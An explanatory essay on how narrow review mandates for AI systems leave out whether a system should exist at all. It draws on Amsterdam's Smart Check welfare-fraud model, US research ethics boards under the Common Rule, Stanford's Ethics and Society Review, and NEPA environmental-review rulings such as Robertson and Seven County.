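# Narrow review mandates and the question of whether an AI system should exist

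## What a review mandate decides, and the question it can leave out

Universities, governments and companies appoint bodies to review new projects. Ethics committees vet research on people, public agencies study how a road or dam would affect its surroundings, and a growing number of reviewers examine AI systems for bias, privacy and safety. Each body works under a review mandate, the rules that determine which projects it reviews, what it may consider, what test it applies and what it may order. Most of these rules concern how people carry out a project. Few reviewers have the authority to decide the question of warrant, which is whether the project should go ahead at all.

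### A benefits agency and its model

An invented benefits agency receives 10,000 new claims a year. Its caseworkers send 1,000 of them to fraud investigators, who find that 550 are in order. An investigation can mean a demand for bank records, an unannounced home visit and weeks of waiting for money. The agency wants a statistical model that learns from past investigations and gives every claim a risk score. Its data scientists expect to catch the same 450 faulty claims with only 800 investigations, which would spare 200 honest people an investigation each year.

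A reviewer could ask whether the agency is doing this properly, for example whether it holds the records lawfully, whether it has tested the model, and whether the model wrongly flags foreigners more often than citizens. The reviewer could also look for mitigations, which are changes that reduce the harm but let the project proceed, such as dropping a variable or adding a right of appeal. Or the reviewer could ask whether the agency should score its claimants at all.

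Answering that last question requires comparing building the system, on equal terms, with the no-build option, which is not creating or deploying it. The agency would give 10,000 people a suspicion score so that 200 avoid a pointless investigation. It might do as well with a clearer form or a few more caseworkers. A go/no-go judgment is a decision that settles the question and can stop the project.

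The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026) says that whether an AI system should exist depends on whether its purpose is legitimate, its means are ethical and its burdens are fairly distributed. Catching fraud is plainly a legitimate purpose. People would disagree about the means and burdens of the agency's model, and mitigation may not resolve their disagreement. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

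The questions overlap. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats flaws in the data and in the framing of a problem as reasons to doubt whether anyone should build a predictive tool. If the agency's records show whom investigators caught, rather than who cheated, the model may be unable to do the job that was supposed to justify it. A technical reviewer could discover this, but the mandate determines whether the reviewer could act on it.

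### Five parts of a mandate

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) identifies ten components common to impact assessments in fields from city finance to human rights, including the event that triggers an assessment and its time frame. Five parts are enough to trace where the question of warrant is left out: trigger, scope, test, power and timing. Amsterdam is a real counterpart to the invented agency. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, and in 2023 it tried the model on live applications. Journalists later obtained the model and its data, and described the case in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

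The trigger is the condition that brings a project under review. Suppose the agency must submit only those systems that decide claims automatically. Its model merely advises, so no reviewer sees it and nobody asks anything. The distinction is a realistic one. According to the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, there was no automated decision-making: one employee checked each flagged application, another investigated it and yet another made the final decision. (Amsterdam had the model assessed anyway, several times over.)

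Scope is the set of effects and questions a reviewer may consider once a project is under review. The agency's privacy officer may consider how data is stored, accessed and deleted, but not whether fraud checks on poor households do more harm than good or whether the police might later ask for the scores. Some rules set such limits explicitly. Under the US regulations on human-subjects research, for example, review committees should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

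A mandate also sets the test that a project must meet. If the agency's model passes whenever its rate of wrongful flags is about equal across nationalities, an even-handed model passes whether or not it is needed. Radiation protection has a different sort of test, under which a practice must do more good than harm before anyone may adopt it. Data & Society notes that impact assessors typically measure impacts against alternative scenarios, including one with no development. When the city of Menlo Park was considering a large mixed-use development in 2016, its consultants estimated the city's costs and revenues with and without the project. But they expressed everything, including schools and policing, as an effect on the city budget, so even a proper no-build comparison can leave out much of what residents care about.

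The Amsterdam case shows that the wording of a test can change its result. The Algorithm Register entry listed proportionality as one of the model's advantages, because better predictions would mean fewer needless investigations. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called the same model disproportionate. Its members argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way. City staff were comparing the model with their caseworkers, while the council was asking whether the city should profile applicants at all.

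The council's advice also shows the effect of lacking power, meaning the authority to order changes, delay or refusal. In March 2022 the council advised the city to discontinue the experiment. The developers used its feedback to remove potentially discriminatory variables, according to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, and continued. The overview presents these mitigations as a success of citizen participation. They were real changes, but they did not answer the council's objection to the project as a whole.

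The timing of a review matters because a reviewer who sees the agency's model after it has signed a contract and trained its staff can still say no, but an earlier refusal would have saved that money and work. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that the council was "being informed" and had no vote. Early reviewers, however, have little to examine. Before the pilot, internal tests had shown a 20% gain in accuracy, and the team had corrected an initial bias against migrants. On live applications, the model showed a new bias against Dutch nationals and women, which nobody reading the plans in 2019 could have foreseen.

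### Breadth and the power to refuse

A body's power to refuse a system is separate from the range of issues it may consider. The Participation Council could raise any issue but had no power to stop anything. The invented agency's privacy officer might be able to block the model, but only if the agency has no legal basis for using the records. If it has one, the officer would have to let the model through. Only a body with both a broad mandate and the power to refuse can make a go/no-go judgment on the question of warrant.

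In Amsterdam, politicians held that combination. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council later agreed. Accounts conflict on how well the model worked. The Pulitzer Center article reports that it flagged more applicants than intended and did no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam appears more favourable, with better performance, fewer false alarms and an inconclusive analysis of bias. In both accounts, the stated reason for stopping was that the city could not rule out discrimination. Some of the team wanted another 12 months to refine the model. If they had succeeded, that reason would have disappeared, but the Participation Council's objection would have remained as it was in March 2022. A project can therefore end without anyone having decided whether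 it was justified.

A narrow mandate makes sense as long as someone takes up the questions it leaves out. A privacy officer knows privacy law but has no special standing to decide how a city should treat its poor, while elected officials answer to voters for that decision. In Amsterdam the specialists went first, and the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all gave their approval. IJmker worried afterwards that the "many protocols" had obscured political questions, such as the city's position on profiling, which it had never settled as policy.

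Deciding not to use a system can also harm people. When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The option of not building a system deserves the same scrutiny as the model, and reviewers who don't compare the two can wrongly approve a system or wrongly reject one.

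### What it is that should or should not exist

"Should this system exist?" is ambiguous until someone specifies the system. People ask it about research projects, models, single deployments and whole classes of uses.

In the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale asks whether anyone should even do research on software that infers criminal tendencies from faces. He does not think it is enough to show that the inferences are unreliable. The benefits agency is deciding about one deployment. If a vendor trained the model and sells it to forty agencies, a reviewer at the vendor faces a harder problem, because the answer has to cover buyers and purposes that nobody can list yet. The records and methods behind a fraud score can also be used to help people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city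 did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance and had not applied for it.

Some positions are broader still and cover a whole class of uses. Amnesty International holds that the public sector should not use AI for decisions of this kind about people's lives. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits such systems for government ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions.

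A decision at one level often doesn't answer the question at another. A national ban on scoring claimants would cover every case, including any in which the model would have done good, but the agency's refusal to use the model would not decide the matter for the next town. Reviewers who see one deployment at a time may therefore approve twenty, each for sensible local reasons, without anyone deciding whether the country should have twenty.

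### How the complaint arose in computing

Computing researchers raised worries of this kind before the current wave of AI. In 2011 Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, asked their colleagues in human-computer interaction to value findings that a technology should not be built. They proposed that designers ask whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work equally well, whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves a computable substitute for the problem instead of the problem itself. One example was a plan to map the warm and cool parts of a garden with temperature sensors to decide where to plant tomatoes. Gardeners have managed this for centuries, and a neighbour could advise. Baumer and Silberman were not against technology, and one of their closing recommendations is headed "Don't Stop Building".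 They also meant the questions for designers to ask themselves, and nobody was required to answer them.

Over the next several years, researchers began measuring bias in algorithms, and a sharper version of the complaint followed. In their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum asked "Which systems really deserve to be built?" and who decides. Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) illustrates the danger of reducing bias without asking these questions, using a case from the digital rights lawyer Cindy Cohn. By this account, the Chinese state improved its recognition of black faces by persuading an African government to share its driving-licence photographs. This made the system less biased, but it also made black people in China as easy to identify and round up as everyone else.

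*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire of audits limited to fairness, accountability and transparency. It describes a company that uses an algorithm to find old people with few friends, sends drones to collect them and turns them into food. Posing as auditors, the authors find that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but as few as 0.7% of some other groups. After the engineers collect more data, the rate for every group lies between 41% and 57%. The system now counts as fair because it selects more people from every other group, while the rate for those white men is unchanged. Selected people also get ten seconds to object. The paper's discussion concedes that such a frame "ignores whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

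This argument shows that a system can pass a test of even-handedness whatever its purpose is. It is not evidence of how often real audits approve bad projects. The example is also easier than most, because everybody already condemns the act and the law forbids it. With the benefits agency, decent people disagree about the act itself, and someone needs the authority to decide between them.

Pasquale gave the dispute its best-known labels, also in 2019. The first wave of work on algorithmic accountability tries to improve existing systems, while the second asks whether they should be used at all and, if so, who should govern them. When facial recognition fails on minority faces, first-wave researchers try to make it more accurate, and second-wave critics consider banning it or licensing it only for socially productive uses. Pasquale thought the two waves were largely complementary for now,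 since any delay the critics win gives reformers time to work. But Pasquale also warned LPE Project readers that those who want to fix the computational evaluation of people would clash with those open to ending it. In another essay, *Odd Numbers*, published in Real Life, Pasquale admitted to having been "part of the problem" because a 2016 talk had focused on fairer procedures for rating Uber drivers and played down the question of whether monitoring of workers should have any limit.

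*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the mulching paper, renews the complaint. It mocks pluralistic alignment, the effort to fit language models to the differing values of many communities, by inventing a company that adjusts its choice of victims to local preferences. The paper states that not all alignment work is evil, and argues only that treating values as a technical setting may not be enough.

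*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes non-development, an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. It reports relatively little work on what leads organisations to take up AI development. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts 226 published tools for responsible AI by project stage. Of the 82 tools whose makers had validated them in some way, if only on a hypothetical case, 59.8% dealt with statistical modelling. Only 17.1% dealt with the stage at which an organisation asks, among other things, whether adding AI would bring a net benefit over the status quo. The count excludes tools made for governments and policymakers, so it reflects what is available to organisations and is limited evidence of what regulators may do. For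 that early stage, the study found only one validated tool meant for the communities a system would affect, a jury-style procedure from Microsoft.

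## How research ethics boards came to set wider consequences aside

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve covered research on human subjects before it starts. Unlike Amsterdam's Participation Council, an IRB can reject a project, and the university's officials cannot then approve it. But an IRB may reject a project only on certain grounds, which do not include what other people later do with the findings.

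Congress required research ethics boards in the National Research Act of 1974, after hearings that covered the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men untreated. Researchers call the main regulations the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. Their text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), from the Department of Health and Human Services.

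### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Universities often also send their IRBs research that no such agency funds, as the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has pointed out.

Research here means a systematic investigation that aims to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The definition excludes journalism, oral history, public health surveillance, and some work for criminal justice and national security. It would probably also exclude the invented benefits agency's fraud model project, because the agency wants the model for its own use and could build and run it without trying to add to general knowledge.

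If a project is research, the next step is to check whether it involves a human subject. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator gathers information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator handles. Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. A claimant whose named file is used to train a fraud model may therefore be a subject, but someone the finished model flags two years later is not, because no researcher is studying her.

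Some IRBs read the definition even more strictly. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that Stanford University's IRB does not consider a study to involve human subjects if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour.

Other projects do have human subjects but are exempt. Researchers can reuse identifiable private information without IRB approval if it is publicly available, or if they record it so that nobody can readily tell whose it is and do not contact or re-identify anyone. Projects that federal agencies run or support to study public benefit programmes, including the procedures for obtaining benefits, are also exempt. A federal trial of fraud scoring might qualify, although the agency would first have to list it publicly.

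Officials had kept welfare experiments away from IRBs before. David Mathews, Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department later became HHS, wrote in the *Secretary's Interpretation of "Subject at Risk"* (1976) that the rules were never intended to protect people from the effects of research on social or economic change. On this reading, an experiment did not put welfare recipients "at risk" by making some of them, but not others, report their income more often, work for their benefits or accept lower payments. Mathews compared their situation with that of the average American, who has to work for a living.

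As a result, much research on AI never reaches an IRB. In *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, published by PRIMR, an association for research-ethics professionals, executive director Elisa Hurley attributes this gap partly to the data. Companies, which are often unregulated, hold much of it, and much of the rest is public or stripped of names. Hurley also cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who points out that the harms of AI are unusually distributed, with fairly low risk to the people in the training data and serious risk to the people the tool is later used on.

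### What an IRB may weigh

An IRB can approve, reject or require changes to the projects that reach it. Before approving one, it must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, for instance by using procedures that patients are undergoing anyway. The researchers must also choose subjects fairly, seek informed consent and, where appropriate, monitor the data to keep subjects safe and protect their privacy. The risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

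The last criterion bears on the question of warrant, because a committee that weighs the importance of some knowledge has to consider whether it is worth having. But two sentences later, the rule largely excludes that question by requiring IRBs to leave the "possible long-range effects" of using the new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, out of the risks they weigh. As PRIMR's article points out, this makes the weighing lopsided, because IRBs count the promise of new knowledge in a study's favour without counting the harm that could come from using it.

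Suppose a university team wants to train a fraud model on the bank records of 200 benefit claimants who agree to take part. An IRB could refuse if the records might leak, if claimants would feel that their benefits depended on saying yes, or if a poor design exposed them to needless risk. It could not refuse on the grounds that a working model would give 10,000 people a year a suspicion score.

### Where the clause came from

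The clause goes back to a national commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study the protection of research subjects. The commission surveyed IRB members, investigators and subjects at 61 institutions and held three public hearings. Its recommendations on IRBs appeared in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). In a comment on weighing risks and benefits, the commission wrote that an IRB should count only those that may result from the conduct of the research. For example, if patients would receive a therapy anyway, its risks are not risks of the study. The commission also excluded the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research, such as effects on a public policy concerning one segment of the population.

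The comment gives no argument for this exclusion, but its context suggests a reason. Under the 1974 Act, IRBs existed to protect the rights of research subjects, and the commission did not want them to become general judges of what was worth studying. It wrote that where subjects faced no significant risk, an IRB should not stop a study because the science seemed marginal.

The commission also said that the wider effects "may be relevant to a policy decision by an institution" about whether it wanted the research done there, and that the IRB could advise the institution's leaders. So in 1978 the question of whether research was warranted fell to the institution, although nobody was obliged to raise it.

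HHS turned the clause into a regulation in 1981. It had received more than 500 comments on the commission's report and the draft rules, but few dealt with the clause. A few commenters found it unclear and wanted it deleted, and a few agreed with it. HHS (1981) kept the clause, saying that it was clearing up confusion, and offered little other argument.

Commenters fought harder over other provisions. Many objected to a requirement that IRBs judge whether a study's methods were appropriate. They argued that the committees lacked the expertise, and some saw the requirement as a threat to academic freedom. HHS withdrew it and left methods to peer review. HHS also gave up a plan to extend mandatory review to research it did not fund, which some commenters had called a prior restraint that violated the First Amendment. Hurley later described academic freedom as the traditional reason for tolerating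 the risk that someone will misuse research. In 1981, commenters cited academic freedom against broad IRB powers in general, and HHS did not mention it when explaining the clause.

The Common Rule partly preserves the commission's idea of a separate institutional decision, since university officials may still disapprove a project that their IRB has approved. But the approval criteria do not mention IRB advice on wider effects, and the rule does not require any official to consider those effects.

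### Faces and Reddit users

In 2017 two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, released a study in which they trained an algorithm to infer sexual orientation from photographs people had posted online. Critics feared how repressive governments might use such a tool in countries where homosexuality is dangerous or illegal.

Under the current Common Rule, researchers could probably repeat the study without full IRB review as long as the photographs were publicly available. If an IRB reviewed it anyway, it could ask whether the people in the photographs had agreed to this use and whether the dataset might expose them, but it could not consider the risk to a man whom police photograph five years later in a country that would imprison him.

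Wang and Kosinski presented their work as a warning that such tools were already possible. If they were right, publication might have protected some of the people the critics worried about. A board with a wider scope would have had to estimate whether the protection would outweigh the harm before the study had produced any results.

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, which became public in April 2025, raised a different problem. The researchers had used AI models to write comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and measured how persuasive the comments were. The forum's users did not know that they were arguing with software or taking part in a study. The users were plainly human subjects, and a faculty ethics committee had examined the plan a year earlier.

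After the forum's moderators complained, the university said in a statement that the committee had told the researchers the study was exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the university said that the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force, and that the researchers were responsible for the project. The committee intended to review such studies more strictly in future, and the researchers decided not to publish.

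An American IRB with authority over the study could have blocked it. The Common Rule exempts harmless behavioural experiments, but not those that deceive subjects who haven't agreed beforehand that they may be misled. But the IRB's objection would have concerned the forum's users. It would still have had no authority to ask whether anyone should find out how well hidden bots change people's minds, given who might want to know.

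### The case for a narrow scope, and the replies

IRBs are in some ways badly placed to answer such questions. About three-quarters of the research they review is clinical or biomedical, according to the AAUP. People who are good at judging the risks of a drug trial have no special skill in predicting what an algorithm will do to welfare policy. Research ethics committees can struggle even with the narrower task. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded in its 2022 report *Looking before we leap* that many lack the resources, expertise and training to deal with the risks of AI research.

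Judgments about wider consequences can also depend on reviewers' politics. According to a comment on PRIMR's website, a discussion at one of the association's meetings showed that some IRB staff would regard research as harmful if it could support the value of gun control. Other staff would presumably say the same of research that supported the opposite view. In 1978, about 500 institutions in the United States already had IRBs. If each board could refuse a study because of its likely effect on public policy, an unelected local committee could block research because of its members' political views. Wider review would also add to the delays that researchers already complain about.

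These objections are stronger against some kinds of wider review than others. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, the federal committee that advises HHS on research protections, considers people a study may harm who are not its subjects. A volunteer in a vaccine trial might infect a partner, researchers testing pesticides in one home might expose the neighbours, and a study's findings might stigmatise its subjects' community.

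The Common Rule has little on people outside a study beyond a requirement to report unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others". SACHRP argued that IRBs should protect them anyway, as many already did. It pointed out that the US government had recognised duties to such people when it paid reparations to the infected partners and children of the Tuskegee subjects. The committee accepted that worries about "mission creep" were legitimate, but did not think they justified ignoring the harm. To limit the task, it proposed that IRBs consider only risks greater than those of ordinary life, and take into account how likely, serious and foreseeable each one is and how directly the research would cause it. IRBs should also be able to rely on other bodies with the relevant expertise, such as an infection control office.

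When the harm is close at hand, this convincingly answers the worry about forecasting, since anyone can see that a virus may spread to a spouse. It is less convincing for someone whom a fraud model scores years after the study ended. Harm from a study's findings is close to what the clause excludes, and SACHRP can only advise HHS. SACHRP acknowledged that the rules leave a gap for research on data that identify nobody. It held sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others, individually and collectively responsible for identifying and reducing the harm, but it named no one to decide whether a particular study should go ahead. It wanted IRBs to mitigate harm to a larger group of people by identifying risks and seeking to minimise them, but did not propose that they decide whether research is warranted.

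Hurley wanted to go further and asked whether it was time to revisit a framework that excludes downstream harm. A model that learns from the records of an unequal society will tend to reproduce the inequality, and its users often can't see how it reached a decision. Hurley also argued that because taxpayers fund research expecting a public good, asking scientists to take some responsibility for its consequences is compatible with academic freedom. PRIMR's article leaves open whether to delete the clause or to give the work to separate bodies.

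Deleting the clause would do less than it seems, because the developer of a commercial product may never have to go to an IRB, whatever the IRB is allowed to weigh. One of Hurley's main examples is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers had treated past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm rated them as less needy than they were. For IRBs to consider serious harms like this one, the rules on which projects need review would have to change along with the rules on what IRBs may weigh.

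A commenter on the article suggests that IRBs could act without any new rule, because they already have to judge the importance of the knowledge a study will produce. If people will foreseeably go to prison or lose benefits as a result, the commenter argues, that importance may be negative, and the IRB can count it against the study's benefits. The wording may allow this, but the IRB would then be considering, as part of importance, much of what the clause is meant to exclude. A researcher whose project was refused on those grounds would have good reason to object.

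### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford gave the wider questions to a separate body, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which reviews applications for grants from a large AI institute at the university. Projects therefore come under review even if they have no human subjects, but researchers who get funding elsewhere can avoid it.

Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, report that applicants write a short statement about the risks of their project to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world. Applicants must also set out principles for reducing those risks and show how the research design follows them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

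The institute first judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it would like to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel has included philosophers, historians, sociologists, computer scientists and medical researchers, but no representatives of affected communities. It meets to discuss the most worrying cases, and either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond to its comments. This can take several rounds, and the institute releases no money until the process is complete.

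In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for at least one further round on all six large proposals and on ten (29%) of the seed proposals. Three of the seed proposals went through several rounds. The ESR eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One of the large projects was to build a new generation of AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system that aimed to keep pupils enrolled would focus on those who were easiest to keep. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to working with experts on educational equity. The team had not built anything yet, so these commitments could still change what it builds. A researcher on another project said the panel's concerns came too late to act on because data collection was already over.

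The panel secured weaker commitments from a team that wanted to detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use the technology for surveillance. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, they explained how they would protect their own data, but not what should happen once the technology left the laboratory. They eventually promised to describe the technology's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. Employers who buy such a system will not have to read those papers, but the panel considered the promise appropriate to the level of risk.

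Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their research. All respondents were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those who had not needed a further round would do so only if required. On 26 of the 35 projects, the panel also raised ethical issues that the applicants had missed. In interviews covering 15 projects, however, only four people could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was thinking of reorganising its whole project around privacy.

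This is encouraging but modest evidence. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they had not measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied for the grants because of the review. The survey also measured only researchers' opinions, not the effects on anyone else. For example, 73% agreed that the process made public criticism of their project less likely, which would benefit them even if the public were no safer.

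The ESR was designed to mitigate risks, and it also relies on mitigation because its authority is limited. The institute insisted on keeping the final decision, so the panel can only recommend that it withhold a grant. The organisers regard even that as a last resort, for when long discussion has failed to produce an acceptable plan. They want panel members to act as coaches, though members tended to behave like reviewers and disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection. One argument for coaching is that researchers are likely to be more open about risks with someone who is trying to help them than with someone who may take away their grant.

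The panel approved all 41 proposals, but this doesn't prove that it was lax. The institute had already removed the proposals it considered weak, and an academic project that has barely started is relatively easy to change. But the record can't show whether the ESR would stop a project that no redesign could justify. One medical researcher, who had hoped for more help with that kind of judgement, told the interviewers that the hard part was deciding "whether the positives outweigh the negatives" and that the ESR had not really helped with it.

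## Why environmental review informs decisions but does not make them

An IRB can refuse a study, but it may not weigh what other people later do with the findings. Environmental review in the United States has roughly the opposite limits. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they plan to build, fund or approve, and to compare each project with alternatives, including doing nothing. It does not require them to reject a project, even if its effects would be severe.

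The agency that makes the decision usually also conducts the review. It can often refuse a proposal, but that power comes from other laws, such as the ones that let the Forest Service grant or withhold permits in national forests. NEPA requires the agency to find out and publish the consequences before it decides.

### From proposal to decision

A major federal action triggers NEPA review. A company that builds on its own land with only local permits may never encounter NEPA, but a ski resort in a national forest needs a federal permit. Methow Recreation applied for one in 1978 for Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which became the leading ruling on what NEPA requires, describes the review in detail.

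An agency first screens the project. If it belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect, a categorical exclusion lets the agency skip further study. If the agency is unsure, it writes a short environmental assessment, and if it expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement. The Forest Service wrote an impact statement for Sandy Butte, with almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices.

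The statement has to explain the project's purpose and why it is needed. The Forest Service said its aim was to provide the information needed to evaluate the potential for skiing there and to help officials decide whether to issue a permit. It then compared five levels of development, from no action to a resort with 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers at a time.

The Forest Service expected the valley to change even under the no-action option, because people would still build on private land nearby. Without countermeasures, smoke from their stoves and fumes from their cars would push air quality below state standards, and the larger the resort, the worse the air would be. A fair comparison with not building needs a forecast like this, because a project is responsible only for the difference it makes.

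The study also predicted that 31 of 75 local animal species would decline within a decade and 24 would increase. Officials disagreed most about the mule deer. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15%, mainly because of building outside the forest, while the state's Department of Game warned that the loss could exceed 50%. The statement reported both views. In 1984 the regional forester approved the second-largest option, with 16 lifts for 8,200 skiers, and told staff to find ways to protect the air and the deer.

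### How the courts settled what the Act demands

The first major ruling on NEPA treated the law as requiring more than a written report. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power stations, had long said it had no authority to consider environmental damage. After NEPA passed, the commission adopted rules that let its hearing boards ignore environmental effects other than radiation unless someone raised them. The rules also required the boards to accept other agencies' certificates that a plant met those agencies' standards.

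In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected these rules. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that NEPA had made environmental protection part of every agency's mandate. Officials had to weigh environmental costs against economic and technical benefits in each case and consider every possible approach, "including total abandonment of the project".

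The D.C. Circuit also explained why certificates from other agencies were not enough. A water-quality agency checks whether pollution exceeds the allowable limit, but does not consider what the public gets in return. Pollution just under the limit might be acceptable from a badly needed power station but far too much from one that nobody needs. A project can therefore meet every standard and still not be worth the damage it does, and the court thought only the agency with overall responsibility could judge this.

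In *Calvert Cliffs*, Wright read the Act's procedural requirements strictly but called its substantive policy flexible. He thought courts probably could not reverse an agency's decision on its merits unless the agency had balanced costs and benefits arbitrarily or had clearly given the environment too little weight.

The Supreme Court soon limited judges' role further. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had approved a plan for Manhattan's West Side that included, according to AASHTO's *Stryker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen*, a high-rise with 160 apartments for low-income tenants. Opponents sued. An appeals court ruled that HUD should have treated environmental factors, such as the crowding of low-income housing into one area, as decisive, even if moving to another site would cause delay. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980)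 reversed that ruling because HUD had considered the environmental consequences and a court could not tell it what to choose.

As this case shows, a power to overrule agencies would not always protect vulnerable people. Under NEPA, the "environment" could include who lived in a neighbourhood, and opponents used that broad meaning against homes for poor people.

In the dispute over Sandy Butte, the last in this line of rulings, an appeals court had held that the Forest Service needed a fully developed plan to mitigate the harm and, if it could not get good information about the deer, a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. NEPA requires an agency to discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, but does not require it to adopt any. In this case, the county and the state, rather than the Forest Service, controlled most of the land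 where the harm would occur. The government had already replaced the worst-case requirement with a duty to summarise credible scientific evidence, partly because critics thought worst-case analysis gave too much attention to highly speculative harms.

The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It said the Forest Service could have decided, without violating the act, that downhill skiing was worth the loss of every deer in the herd, as long as it had studied that loss first.

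There is a good argument for reading the Act this way. Congress told agencies to write a detailed statement and specified its contents, but set no level of damage at which they must stop. Judges also have no obvious qualification for weighing the interests of deer against those of skiers. But the Act also declares that the government should use "all practicable means" to protect the environment, and an agency can now satisfy the courts while giving that goal almost no weight.

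### A railway and the oil it would carry

After *Robertson*, opponents of a project could still argue that an agency had left something important out of its environmental impact statement. In May 2025 the Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win.

Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national rail network. Producers had been sending their thick, waxy crude over mountain passes in heated trucks. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, held six public meetings and wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board studied how building and running the line would affect wetlands and wildlife, how much noise it would make, and other effects, but did not fully analyse the drilling that the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the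 Gulf Coast. It approved the railway in December 2021. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because of these and other gaps.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment. The vote was 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, with Justice Neil Gorsuch not taking part. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh's main opinion spoke for only five of the eight justices.

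Kavanaugh gave two reasons. First, courts must defer to an agency's choices about what to study, and in how much detail, if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Second, a court need not overturn an approval because of a flawed environmental impact statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a better study.

Agencies also need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones that would not happen without the project under review. An agency has to consider fish many miles downstream if a railway's construction pollutes a river, but if a new highway might lead someone to build houses beside it, the agency may ignore the effects of the houses. Kavanaugh considered the oil wells and refineries separate projects, like the houses.

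The Board knew about the larger effects. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in her separate opinion that the Board had estimated the additional oil could produce greenhouse gases equal to between 0.04% and 0.1% of the global total. The upper figure is about Sweden's share. One Board member, Oberman, voted against the railway because its "entire purpose" was to stimulate oil production. The Board's majority replied that it could not control what trains carried, since the law requires railways to transport any goods on reasonable request.

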